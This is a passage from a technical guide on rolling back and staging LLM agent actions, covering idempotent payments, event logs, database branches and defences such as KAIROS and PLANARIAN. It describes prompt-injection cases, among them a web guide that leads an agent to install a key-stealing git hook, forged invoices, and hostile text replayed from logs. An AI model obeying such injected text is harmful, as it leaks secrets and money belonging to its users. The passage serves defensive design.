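| Delayable | Email a customer or pay an invoice | Hold it and tell the agent that it is queued | Discard it |
| Neither | Buy a non-refundable ticket whose number the next step needs | Decide at once, with the information available so far | Refuse it, because no later check can help |

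A web request that could leak private data through its address is also in the last group, because the agent can't continue without the page.

In the Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, so the agent gets real confirmation numbers, but it holds back the email. If the flight fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings, starting with those that depend on others, and discards the email.

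Cancelling a booking is an example of compensation, which offsets an action that nobody can erase. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) notes that compensation restores only a state that counts as equivalent to the original. The hotel may keep a fee, and other customers may have seen the room as unavailable. Compensating for a payment means asking for a refund, which works if Northgate received too much but not if the money went to an attacker. Compensation can also fail, and Atomix reports these failures to a person.

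A task can end up half done even when its actions are delayed. If it releases a payment and then an email, the email service may reject the message after the payment has gone out. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no layer above the tools can make two separate services act together or not at all.

In simulated retail tasks with faults in 30% of tool calls, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftover changes, while six other recovery methods completed at most 7%. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the work completed 16, but this method can't take back a sent email. In a separate test, Atomix stopped all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released the 500 that should. These results depend on correct descriptions of the tools. If a programmer marks email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately.

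### A crash just after the payment

Suppose the clerk's £4,200 payment to Northgate has passed validation. The orchestrator sends it, the payment service moves the money, and the orchestrator crashes before the reply arrives. After restarting, it can't determine whether the request was lost or only the reply, so paying again may send Northgate £8,400, while not retrying may leave Northgate unpaid.

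Payment services solve this with idempotency keys. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, as Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains. The orchestrator attaches a unique string, the key, to the payment. If the service sees the same key again, it returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. With a key, the crash goes as follows:

1. In one database transaction, the orchestrator marks invoice NP-0417 as "paying", uses up the clerk's approval, and writes an outbox entry with the account, amount and key. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) combines these steps so that no second attempt can use the same approval.
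2. It marks the entry as "sending" and sends the payment.
3. The service pays Northgate, and the orchestrator crashes.
4. After restarting, the orchestrator finds an entry marked "sending" with no result. It sends exactly the same request with the same key.
5. The service recognises the key and returns the original result. The orchestrator then marks the invoice as paid.

This also prevents the half-finished work in the original invoice example. The invoice stays at "paying" until the orchestrator has determined what happened, so the next run doesn't pay it again.

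The orchestrator has to store the key before it sends anything. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a rounded time. If the orchestrator recalculated such a key after the crash, the rounded time might have changed, and the service would treat the retry as a new payment. The same would happen if the model rewrote the request with a slightly different description.

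Keys also expire. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and then treats any request that reuses it as new. If the orchestrator crashed on Friday and retried on Monday, it could pay twice, so it should look up old payments before retrying them. While Stripe still has the key, it rejects a request that reuses the key with different details. If a colleague reduces the bill to £3,900 before the retry, the orchestrator has to find out what happened to the first payment before it sends the new amount.

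Many services don't accept keys. Among the test tools in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), only two of the eleven operations that needed a key accepted one. Without a key, the orchestrator can search for the payment and retry only if it finds none, but the first request may still arrive after the search. If the service doesn't support search either, the orchestrator should report the payment as uncertain and ask a person.

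The same paper found that leading models usually don't treat a timeout as proof of failure. They checked before retrying when a lookup could show whether the action had gone through, partly because the prompt told them to act exactly once. The orchestrator can enforce this rule more reliably, provided its own software doesn't repeat requests. Many programs automatically resend a request that gets no reply, and these repeats aren't reported to the model. An orchestrator may also create a key but fail to use it. In *Janus* (2026), the outbox records a key, but the component that calls MCP tools doesn't pass it on, so a crash can still repeat the call.

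Cordon's outbox stores keys and doesn't resend an action after a crash unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Its reported rollback tests cover bad steps in local files but not a crash during a payment. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system with a similar outbox, doesn't test this kind of crash either. Mohammadi and colleagues checked Atomix's protection against it only with small tests of the code.

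In tests of a system called EffectMatch, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, stopped programs in 90 runs after they had saved the correct business result but before they had recorded that the task was complete. New programs halted instead of continuing in all 90 cases. This prevents later steps from relying on an uncertain result, but someone then has to work out what happened.

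### What Cordon achieved in tests

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks, each with several tool calls. The tasks combined five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret through a command or deleting many files, with nine kinds of existing defence. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Protection | Stopped in time | Noticed too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
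| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison favours Cordon. Its designers wrote the test cases to contain problems that can be seen only by looking at the whole task, and they built the rival defences themselves as simplified versions of common approaches. Each of the nine versions faced only five cases, so the 14 successes don't show what a company would achieve with several defences together. The tests are good evidence that Cordon's rules work on the problems they target, but they give no rate for attacks in general.

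Staging did not noticeably reduce the agent's performance on ordinary work. On selected customer service tasks from τ-bench, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the rate was 100% both with and without Cordon.

Over 15 trials, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back a bad step, and the agent could always continue afterwards. Restoring files with git took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, because git ignored untracked files. A more thorough git cleanup removed these differences but did not restore changed file permissions, so three of 15 trials still failed. Cordon's rollback is quick because it does most of the work before anything goes wrong, but the full sequence of failed step, rollback and continuation took longer with Cordon (179 milliseconds) than with git (100 to 111).

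The paper also reports that Cordon made tasks 24.6% to 27.9% faster, but this excludes the time spent waiting for approval. The table includes it:

| How the test answered approval requests | Mean time per task | Change | Model calls in all 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staging, no requests | 25.55 s | | 162 |
| Approved all | 31.35 s | +22.7% | 119 |
| Rejected all | 23.64 s | −7.5% | 125 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | +21.8% | 127 |

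Chen and colleagues attribute the saving to Cordon stopping risky work early, which spared the agent further model calls. This doesn't fully explain the results, because the agent made the fewest calls when the test approved everything. All 45 tasks were risky, so the figures also don't show that staging speeds up ordinary work.

Fixed policies rather than people answered the approval requests in the test. The published figures imply that approvals took about 12 to 13 seconds per task when every request was approved. The time saving disappears once approvals take more than six or seven seconds. If the clerk needed a minute to read a request, a task would take about three times as long as without Cordon.

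Cordon can roll back only changes that pass through it. If a tool changes data in a way that Cordon can't observe, Cordon either blocks the tool or records that the action can't be undone. Each tool needs a description of what it reads and changes, and a wrong description can let an action take effect early.

### Deciding later, with more evidence

Cordon can miss changes that a plugin makes outside its declared tools. But it also watches the files that commands change, so the criticism of systems that intercept tool calls applies to it only partly. KAIROS avoids missing a plugin's undeclared changes by running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and checking every file change and network request that leaves it. These checks treat a tool call and a script the agent wrote the same way.

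KAIROS can release a change, refuse it or defer the decision. It releases a change if the values that control it, such as a message's recipient, come from trusted sources. It defers most other changes for a separate model or a person to decide later.

Hempel and colleagues show why waiting to judge a change can help. In their example, a programming agent follows a web guide's instructions to install a hook, a script that git runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use harmless hooks, so the instructions alone don't reveal an attack. KAIROS holds the hook in a layer that only the agent can see while the agent continues its task. When the agent saves the code, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. KAIROS blocks the request, and the attempt gives the reviewing model a good reason to discard the hook. A hook that acted only after the task ended would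 leave no such evidence.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, KAIROS reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. Its utility without an attack was 85.1%, compared with 82.7% for the unprotected agent. When KAIROS refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, utility fell to 42.7%, while attack success hardly changed. About half of the completed tasks therefore depended on deferral and later review. These tests used AgentDojo's simulated tools, so they evaluate the decision rules but not the virtual machine.

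The review is also a weak point, because the reviewing model has to read untrusted text. When another model repeatedly rewrote the attacks, 8.8% of them succeeded. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's.

Agents have more trouble continuing a task as held changes accumulate. On AgentDyn's open-ended tasks under attack, agents kept 90% of their utility when they continued past one held change, but only 62% after two or more. KAIROS can discard a change to a file, but it can't remove the change from the model's context. The agent may therefore treat a refused payment as completed, so KAIROS has to notify it of the refusal.

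### Transactions with a validator that judges meaning

Databases promise four properties for transactions, known by the initials ACID. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, propose a version of each for agents:

| Property | In a database | In an agentic transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All the changes happen or none do | Results become visible only after every required step and check succeeds, and the system undoes or compensates for the rest |
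| Consistency | The data still obeys its declared rules | The result meets the user's goal and agrees with the evidence, even if the agent reasons differently each time |
| Isolation | Transactions running together don't interfere beyond an agreed limit | Agents don't mislead each other through shared files, prompts or memories |
| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | The result, its evidence and the information needed for recovery survive without the model's context |

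Consistency changes the most. A database can check that an amount is positive or that an invoice number exists, but no fixed rule can check whether an analysis answers the user's question. The validator has to judge that, and it may be wrong.

The prototype, ACID-Agent, analyses data in short cycles. It explores the files, writes and runs some code, and then validates the result. If validation fails, it discards the attempt and tries again, up to twice. The validator looks for program errors, asks a model to review the work, and measures how strongly the evidence supports each decision. For this last check, it calculates a small model's confidence in a piece of text $y$ of $n$ tokens, given a context $x$:

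$$c(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right)$$

This is the typical probability the model gives to each token. ACID-Agent calculates it for important parts of the code, once with the evidence in the context and once without. If the two values are close, the evidence made little difference, so the code may be based on a guess.

The check measures whether a decision follows from the evidence but doesn't test whether the evidence is true. A forged invoice strongly supports paying the account number printed on it, so this kind of check could favour the attacker's account. Such a check can complement labels and fixed rules but can't replace them.

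ACID-Agent scored 74.6% on 104 data analysis tasks from KramaBench with the Qwen3.5 model, while Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 64.0% with the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the gain was only 3.2 points, and the cost per task rose from $0.12 to $0.61. In one subject area, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts stayed in the workspace and memory, which supports discarding them completely.

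These tasks involve only files, with no payments, emails or colleagues changing the data. They show that checking and retrying can improve an analysis, but they don't test compensation or protection from other people's edits. About a quarter of the possible score is still missing, so a "consistent" result in this sense is much less certain than one in a database.

### Approving a staged change as a whole

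Staging also lets a person approve the finished set of changes once, instead of approving each call. The clerk would see that the task pays £4,200 to Northgate's account on file, marks invoice NP-0417 as paid and changes nothing else. She can see how the steps fit together before she approves them.

She can also see changes that no call mentions. Databases can contain triggers, rules that make further changes automatically. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent marks an invoice as paid, and a trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. They built 38 pairs of tasks, each pair containing a clean version and one with a hidden change. The reviewer got identical information about both versions, so it had no way to tell them apart. GPT-5.6 Sol approved both versions in 8 pairs and neither in the other 30, so it let 8 hidden changes through and blocked 30 harmless tasks. A check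 on the actual outcomes classified all 76 tasks correctly.

EffectMatch makes this check in an ordinary database. Before the agent acts, the application lists the approved changes, $A$. EffectMatch then runs the agent's command in an open transaction and records the command's actual changes, $E$. It commits the transaction only if $E = A$ and it can establish that it has captured every change within a defined boundary. On three database tasks with planted faults, a rule that checked only the agent's commands accepted all 27 wrong results. EffectMatch rejected all 27 and accepted every correct result.

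Someone has to specify $A$ in advance, which is easy for a known invoice but hard when the clerk asks the agent to deal with whatever Northgate sent. EffectMatch also locks the tables involved until it commits or rolls back, so a person reviewing the changes needs a separate copy of the data, such as a database branch.

Software teams already review changes this way. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an agent can read a project but can't write to it directly. GitHub stores the agent's proposed changes until the agent finishes, runs fixed checks on them, such as removing passwords, and applies them in a later stage. A proposed code change arrives as a pull request, which a person can read as a whole before accepting it. Staging can't make up for excessive access. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that researchers used a public post to steer a workflow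 that could read private projects and write public comments.

This approval, like the approval of a single message, should cover one exact set of changes. If the version check fails, the payment should go back to the clerk. A refund or a new attempt at a different amount needs its own approval.

Reviewing changes only at the end has drawbacks too. The agent may do an hour of work that the clerk then rejects, and she may skim a list of fifty changes as carelessly as she would click through fifty prompts. Some actions can't wait, so she still has to decide on those one at a time. None of the experiments with Cordon, KAIROS or EffectMatch used human reviewers, so they don't show whether people catch more mistakes in one long summary than in many short requests.

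## Logs, snapshots and branches for restoring state

Staging catches many bad changes before they take effect, but some will get through, and then someone has to restore an earlier state. An agent has a record of its work, including the request, the calls it has made and the approvals it is waiting for. This record is separate from the state of the systems the agent works on, such as the supplier database, so restoring one does not restore the other. Rewinding the agent's record does not bring back deleted rows, and restoring the database leaves the agent with a record of changes that have been undone.

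### The stateless step

Many orchestrators keep an agent's progress in the memory of a running program, so a crash loses it. Horthy (2025), in *12-Factor Agents*, a talk on his guide of the same name, recommends that the application store all of this state itself and supply what the agent needs at each step. The agent is then effectively stateless, and each step is a function:

$$(x_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) = \mathrm{step}(x_t, e_{t+1})$$

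Here $x_t$ is the agent's record so far and $e_{t+1}$ is a new event, such as a message from the clerk or a tool's result. The step returns the next record $x_{t+1}$ and a set of proposed actions $A_{t+1}$. The step usually includes a model call, but nothing has to keep running between steps. Programmers call this kind of function a reducer, although Horthy admits that the name is an imperfect fit for an agent with several steps.

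This design makes pausing easy. Suppose a payment to Northgate has to wait overnight for the clerk's approval. The orchestrator saves the record in a database under an identifier and stops. When the approval arrives with that identifier, the orchestrator loads the record, adds the approval as a new event and calls the model again. Horthy advises storing technical progress, such as the current step and number of retries, together with business facts, such as messages and pending approvals.

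A system can send the model just part of the stored record. For example, Horthy recommends removing error messages from the context after a later call succeeds, because old errors can trap an agent in a loop. He bases this advice on his own work and on conversations with more than 100 founders and engineers, and he gives no measurements.

### Rebuilding the record from a log

The orchestrator could save only the latest record and overwrite it at each step. It would then have no way to return to an earlier one or to find out how the agent got there. Event sourcing, a method much older than LLM agents, keeps every event instead, in a log that programs can add to but not edit. A program computes the present record by applying all the events in order:

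$$x_n = g(\ldots g(g(x_0, e_1), e_2) \ldots, e_n)$$

The function $g$ applies one event to the record and never calls a model, because the model's earlier answers are already in the log as events. For the £4,200 invoice, the log might contain:

| Event | Record after applying it |
|---|---|
| 1. The clerk asks the agent to pay invoice NP-0417 | Request open |
| 2. The model proposes a payment to the account on file | Payment proposed |
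| 3. The clerk approves the payment | Payment approved |
| 4. The orchestrator starts sending the payment | Payment sent, result unknown |
| 5. The payment service confirms the payment | Invoice paid |

An auditor applies only the first three events to see what the agent was about to do when the clerk approved the payment. If the orchestrator crashes after the fourth event, replaying the log returns it to "result unknown", and it can retry with the stored idempotency key.

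### How ESAA separates intentions from changes

Dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, applies event sourcing to agents that write software. The agents can't change the project's files. They emit intentions, and an ordinary program decides whether to apply them:

1. The orchestrator gives an agent a task and a shortened view of the project's state.
2. The agent returns a structured message that contains either proposed file changes or a report of a problem.
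3. The orchestrator checks the format of the message and whether this kind of task may change those files. If a check fails, it logs a rejection and changes nothing.
4. If the message passes, the orchestrator records the proposal, writes the files and logs the change.
5. It rebuilds the list of tasks from the log and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. If this differs from the stored hash, the list and the log no longer agree.

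Nobody can reopen a completed task. If an agent later finds a defect, the orchestrator creates a new task to fix it, so the log still shows that the first attempt was wrong.

Dos Santos Filho reports two case studies. The first, a simple website with nine tasks, produced 49 events. In the second, four models from three companies worked for about 15 hours on a 50-task dashboard for a medical clinic, producing 86 events. In the paper's account of the second project, only 31 of the 50 tasks were complete and most of the user interface was still to be built, although the abstract says that both projects ended successfully.

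The orchestrator rejected no messages in either project. The models therefore kept to the required format, but the projects never tested whether the checks would stop a bad proposal.

The hash check is also limited to the list of tasks, including the names of their files. It doesn't cover what the files contain, so it would still pass if someone altered a line of code. The clinic project's log has only five kinds of event, such as an agent claiming or completing a task, and none of them records a file change. Replaying that log would restore the list of finished tasks but not the software, so a company that used it would still need snapshots or git to restore the files.

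### What an event log costs

Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*, measured the cost of a log in OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. OpenHands saves each event as a separate small file, so it never rewrites the earlier history. Wang and colleagues took 39,870 events from 433 coding conversations and passed them through the software that saves and reloads them:

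| Measure | Median | 95th percentile | Longest conversation (358 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to save one event | 0.20 ms | 0.31 ms | Not reported |
| Time to recover after a crash | 7.4 ms | 14.9 ms | 32.1 ms |
| Storage per conversation | 380 KB | 1.4 MB | 3.4 MB |

According to the paper's text, recovery takes less than 20 ms even for the longest conversation, which contradicts the 32.1 ms in its results. Recovery does take less than 20 ms for at least 95% of the conversations. Either time is negligible compared with a model call, which typically takes 1 to 30 seconds.

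During recovery, OpenHands also looks for actions that have no recorded result, which the orchestrator then has to check with the outside service.

In a 15-day comparison with real users, failures caused by the system itself fell from 78 to 30 per thousand conversations when OpenHands moved to its new design. Most of the failures that disappeared came from connections between separate machines, which the new design avoids by running the agent and its tools together, so the drop is little evidence about event logs.

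### What replay can't restore

A model can give different answers to the same question, so a replay that called the model again could produce a different history. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents ActiveGraph, which stores each model response under a hash of the complete request, and each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. When the same request comes up during a replay, ActiveGraph returns the stored response. In a strict mode, it reruns the agent's code and stops at the first event that differs from the log. This exposes code that depends on something unrecorded, such as the current time.

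ActiveGraph can also fork a run, starting a second version from any event in the log. If a developer changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the earlier steps need no new model calls. In Nakajima's demonstration, two 671-event runs produced identical logs. Both used prerecorded responses from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, so the result shows that the bookkeeping is repeatable but doesn't show that an agent would act the same way twice.

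After the fork point, tool calls are live again, so a forked run acts on the same outside world as the original. If a developer forks the accounts agent's run just before it pays Northgate, the original payment has still gone out, and the new run can pay Northgate a second time. The developer should connect the fork to a simulated payment service.

Recorded outputs also go out of date. A replay of Monday's run returns Monday's account number, which is what an auditor needs, but an orchestrator that resumes the work on Tuesday should first reread the live record.

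A log can also preserve hostile text. If a forged email was in the agent's context, the log probably contains it, and an orchestrator that rebuilds the context from the log will include the email again. The injection can then take effect after every restart, much like a poisoned memory. Deleting the event that contains the email would damage the audit trail and could break later events that depend on it. It is safer to keep the event in the log but exclude it from the model's input.

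OpenHands already has a mechanism like this for long conversations. It adds an event that lists which earlier events to leave out of the context and gives a summary to use instead. The log stays complete. To keep hostile text out of the context, the orchestrator would also have to omit the summary and any later events that repeat the text. In ActiveGraph, each event can record which event triggered it, which would help an investigator find those later events.

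### Copy-on-write branches

To restore an outside system, the company needs an earlier version of the system's data. Copying a whole database before every task would be slow and expensive, so some databases use copy-on-write. They divide their data into pages, blocks of a few kilobytes, and copy a page only when someone changes it:

1. When the agent starts a task, the database creates a branch by recording the point at which it begins. It copies no data.
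2. When the agent reads a page that it has not changed, the database returns the original page, which the branch shares with the live version.
3. When the agent first changes a page, the database makes a private copy for the branch and changes only the copy.
4. At the end, someone discards the private pages or merges the changes into the live version.

If $S(p)$ is page $p$ as it was when the branch began and $D$ is the set of private pages, a read in the branch returns:

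$$B(p) = \begin{cases} D(p) & \text{if the branch has changed page } p \\ S(p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A branch that changes 50 pages of a million-page database needs storage for about 50 new pages. Discarding the branch also takes little work, because the live pages never changed. However, the database must keep old versions of pages as long as any branch uses them, so forgotten branches can use up storage.

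Agents appear to use branches far more than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli et al., 2025) reports that agents at Neon, which offers PostgreSQL databases with branches, created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people. The paper gives no data or method for these figures, so they are only a rough indication. The number of rollbacks also doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes, because an agent may try several solutions on purpose and discard all but the best.

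Ordinary database transactions can also hold changes back and discard them, but they suit short jobs. *BRANCHBENCH* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) explains that a long transaction stops the database from clearing out old data. An agent also can't keep two alternatives side by side in one transaction, because returning to an earlier point erases everything after it. Branches can exist side by side and last as long as the agent needs them.

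### How well current databases branch

BranchBench, the benchmark that Ang and colleagues built, gives a database five kinds of work that an agent might do. In each step, a program creates a branch, changes some data, runs queries to evaluate the result and sometimes deletes the branch. Ang and colleagues allowed two hours for each kind of work. They tested several systems, and none finished all five. The two that got furthest overall were Neon and Dolt, a database that tracks versions of data much as git tracks versions of code:

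| Kind of work | Steps required | Neon completed | Dolt completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing software | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Finding the cause of a failure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleaning data | 200 | 26 | 200 |
| Searching a tree of possible plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulating many possible futures | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon and Dolt failed for different reasons. Neon gives each active branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast but makes branches slow to start. Creating a branch took about 25 times as long as in Dolt, and switching to one took up to 1,500 times as long. Dolt runs all its branches in one process and creates them almost instantly, but its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

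The comparison is not entirely even. Ang and colleagues ran Dolt on their own server but used Neon's hosted service, so Neon's times include network delays. The service allowed only 20 active branches, and this limit stopped Neon in three of the five kinds of work. A different service plan might remove that limit.

These problems mainly affect agents that explore hundreds of alternatives. The accounts agent needs one branch per task, so it would stay far below the limits. BranchBench also tests without other users, so it doesn't measure how branches perform while a company's staff are editing the same database.

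Finding the cause of a failure is the most useful of the five for restoring data. Suppose a total in the database is wrong and any of the last 1,000 changes could have caused the error. The agent creates a branch from before those changes, applies the first 500 and checks the total. If it is wrong, the cause is among those 500, and the agent repeats the test with 250 in a new branch. Each test halves the number of candidates, so about ten branches are enough to find the faulty change. Both Neon and Dolt completed this work.

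### What a PLANARIAN statepoint captures

A database branch leaves out the agent's files and running programs. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that loads a database's layout into a Python program and tries alternative layouts. If the agent restores only the database, the Python program still holds the wrong layout in memory, and if it restores only the program, the changes to the database remain.

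PLANARIAN, the system that Guo and colleagues built, restores all of these together. It saves statepoints, each of which covers:

- the files in the agent's sandbox, through a copy-on-write snapshot
- the programs running in the sandbox, including the contents of their memory
- the agent's position in a list of its calls to outside services

To create a statepoint, PLANARIAN waits for current tool calls to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes the sandbox, saves the three parts and lets the programs continue. Without this pause, the statepoint might combine files from one moment with a database position from another, recording a state that never existed.

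For the third part, PLANARIAN records how to reverse each change to the outside data instead of copying the data. It places a program called a proxy between the agent and the database's MCP server. When the agent sends a command that changes data, the proxy saves the old rows, runs the command and records which rows it affected, all in one database transaction. To return to a statepoint, the proxy reverses the later changes, starting with the most recent, and then PLANARIAN restores the files and programs.

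After a rollback, PLANARIAN keeps the model's context and adds a notice of the rollback, a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. The agent can then avoid repeating a failed approach or assuming that its cancelled changes still exist. But any hostile text in the context also remains.

Guo and colleagues measured the extra time by replaying recorded tool calls with and without PLANARIAN:

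| Test | Extra time with PLANARIAN | Extra time with full copies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build tasks | Less than 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks, with rollback of the database | 3% | Not tested |

PLANARIAN adds little delay because it saves only what has changed since the last statepoint and does most of this while the agent is waiting for the model. With a faster model, less of the saving would fit into that wait. These tests measured time, but not how often the restored data matched the original.

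In the paper's test on a Mario game, an agent with PLANARIAN could return to an earlier position after losing, and it scored 15 times as many points as an agent without it. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, its score was 1.4 times as high. Saving the game also affected its timing, and an agent that had statepoints but couldn't return to them still scored higher than one without any. The results suggest that going back helps when an agent can retry freely, but they don't show a similar gain in office work.

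### What PLANARIAN can't restore

The current version can reverse changes only in SQL databases, and its proxy blocks any call that it can't make reversible. This keeps statepoints restorable, but it would prevent the accounts agent from paying anyone through the proxy. A company would need a separate route for payments, such as an outbox like Cordon's.

PLANARIAN also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. In a shared database, its method of undoing changes could destroy a colleague's work:

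1. The agent updates the contact name in Northgate's record, and the proxy saves the old row.
2. A colleague corrects the account number in the same row.
3. The agent's task fails, and the proxy puts back the old row.

If the proxy restores the whole row, Northgate's record has the old account number again, and the next payment goes to the wrong account. A version check before each reversal would detect the colleague's edit, and a person could then decide which values to keep.

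PLANARIAN can give each fork its own files and programs, but two forks that changed the same live database would interfere with each other. PLANARIAN therefore blocks a fork's access to the database through the proxy unless the database service can create its own branches. For services that can't, Ang, Huang and colleagues suggest replaying earlier responses or simulating the service, though the real service might respond differently.

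### Why merging is the hard step

A branch that turns out badly is easy to discard. If it turns out well, someone has to combine it with a live database that may have changed in the meantime. A common method is a three-way merge, which compares each value in the branch, $x$, with the live value, $y$, and with the value when the branch began, $b$:

$$\mathrm{merge}(b, x, y) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } y = b \text{ or } x = y \\ y & \text{if } x = b \\ \text{conflict} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

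If only one side has changed a value, the merge keeps that change. If both sides have changed it differently, a person or another program has to choose.

A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. Suppose a department has £6,000 left to spend. The agent approves Northgate's £4,200 invoice in its branch, while a colleague approves a £3,000 invoice in the live database. Each approval is within the budget and changes a different row, so the merge accepts both, and the department has now approved £7,200. The validator must therefore check the merged result too, even if the branch passed every check.

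This is harder with several branches. Liu and colleagues point out that agents' branches may have to be consistent with each other as well as with the live database. For example, five agents on separate branches could each stay within the £6,000 but together spend £30,000.

Support for merging is also uneven. Neon has none, according to BranchBench's feature comparison. Ang, Durand and colleagues write that only Dolt fully supports both merging and comparing branches, although their comparison also lists Xata and TigerData as supporting merging. BranchBench does not time merges, which the accounts agent would need to perform after every successful task.

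The company can avoid a general merge by using the branch only to try out changes. The agent works in the branch, and the orchestrator extracts the few changes that matter, such as a new status for invoice NP-0417. It then sends them to the live database through the write path, with the usual version checks and approval. This works well for a handful of changes, but if the agent has rewritten thousands of rows, reapplying them takes longer and is more likely to conflict with other people's edits.

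### Private records in a branch

A branch of the production database gives the agent realistic data, including every customer's address and every supplier's bank details. The agent can't damage the live records from the branch, but it can read the copied data and send it elsewhere. Discarding the branch does not undo a leak. A copy-on-write branch can expose the whole database even though it takes up almost no extra storage.

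*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang et al.) therefore treats protecting state and protecting data as separate problems. In its example, an agent may report total expenses but not any one person's. The agent calculates a department's travel costs twice, once with a certain employee and once without her. Both totals are permitted, but the difference between them is her expenses. The agent changed no data, so a branch would not have prevented the disclosure.

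They propose rules for how a program may derive and use data, similar in purpose to the labels described earlier. Inside a database, these rules added almost no time to a standard set of queries. Extending them to files, prompts and outside tools is still a research problem, because a summary or a calculation can carry the same information in a different form.

The company should give the agent a restricted role in the branch, with the same limits on tables and rows as in the live database. It can also replace private details with invented ones before the agent starts, but this weakens the main advantage of copy-on-write, because changing a detail in every row forces the database to copy nearly every page that holds those rows. If it does this, the company should therefore anonymise one copy and create all its branches from that.

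### Restoring the invoice agent after a failure

Suppose the company later allows the accounts agent to delete duplicate supplier records. It keeps an event log for the agent and enough database history to create a branch from any moment that day. The morning goes as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:10 | The agent mistakes Northgate's record for a duplicate and deletes it, with its payment history |
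| 9:20 | The agent pays another supplier £900 and marks that invoice as paid |
| 9:25 | A colleague corrects a third supplier's account number |
| 9:30 | The agent sends a £250 payment, and the orchestrator crashes before the reply arrives |
| 9:40 | The clerk notices that Northgate is missing |

The obvious response is to restore the whole database to 9:09. This would bring back Northgate's record, but it would also mark the £900 invoice as unpaid and undo the colleague's correction. The agent could then pay the £900 twice and send the third supplier's next payment to the wrong account. The company should restore only what the agent damaged:

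1. An administrator suspends the agent's write credentials and holds its outbox, so nothing else changes during the repair.
2. The orchestrator replays the event log. It finds the deletion, the confirmed £900 payment and the £250 payment with no result.
3. It asks the payment service what happened to the £250, using the stored key, and records the answer in the log.
4. The administrator creates a branch of the database as it was at 9:09. A read-only role retrieves Northgate's record and payment history from the branch.
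5. The orchestrator compares these rows with the live database, in case a colleague has already entered Northgate again. It stages the missing rows, the clerk approves them, and the write path adds them.
6. The orchestrator logs that it has reversed the deletion. It excludes any text that caused the mistake from the agent's context, reads the current records again and restores the agent's credentials, without the permission to delete suppliers.

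None of these steps can recall the £250 if it went to the wrong supplier.
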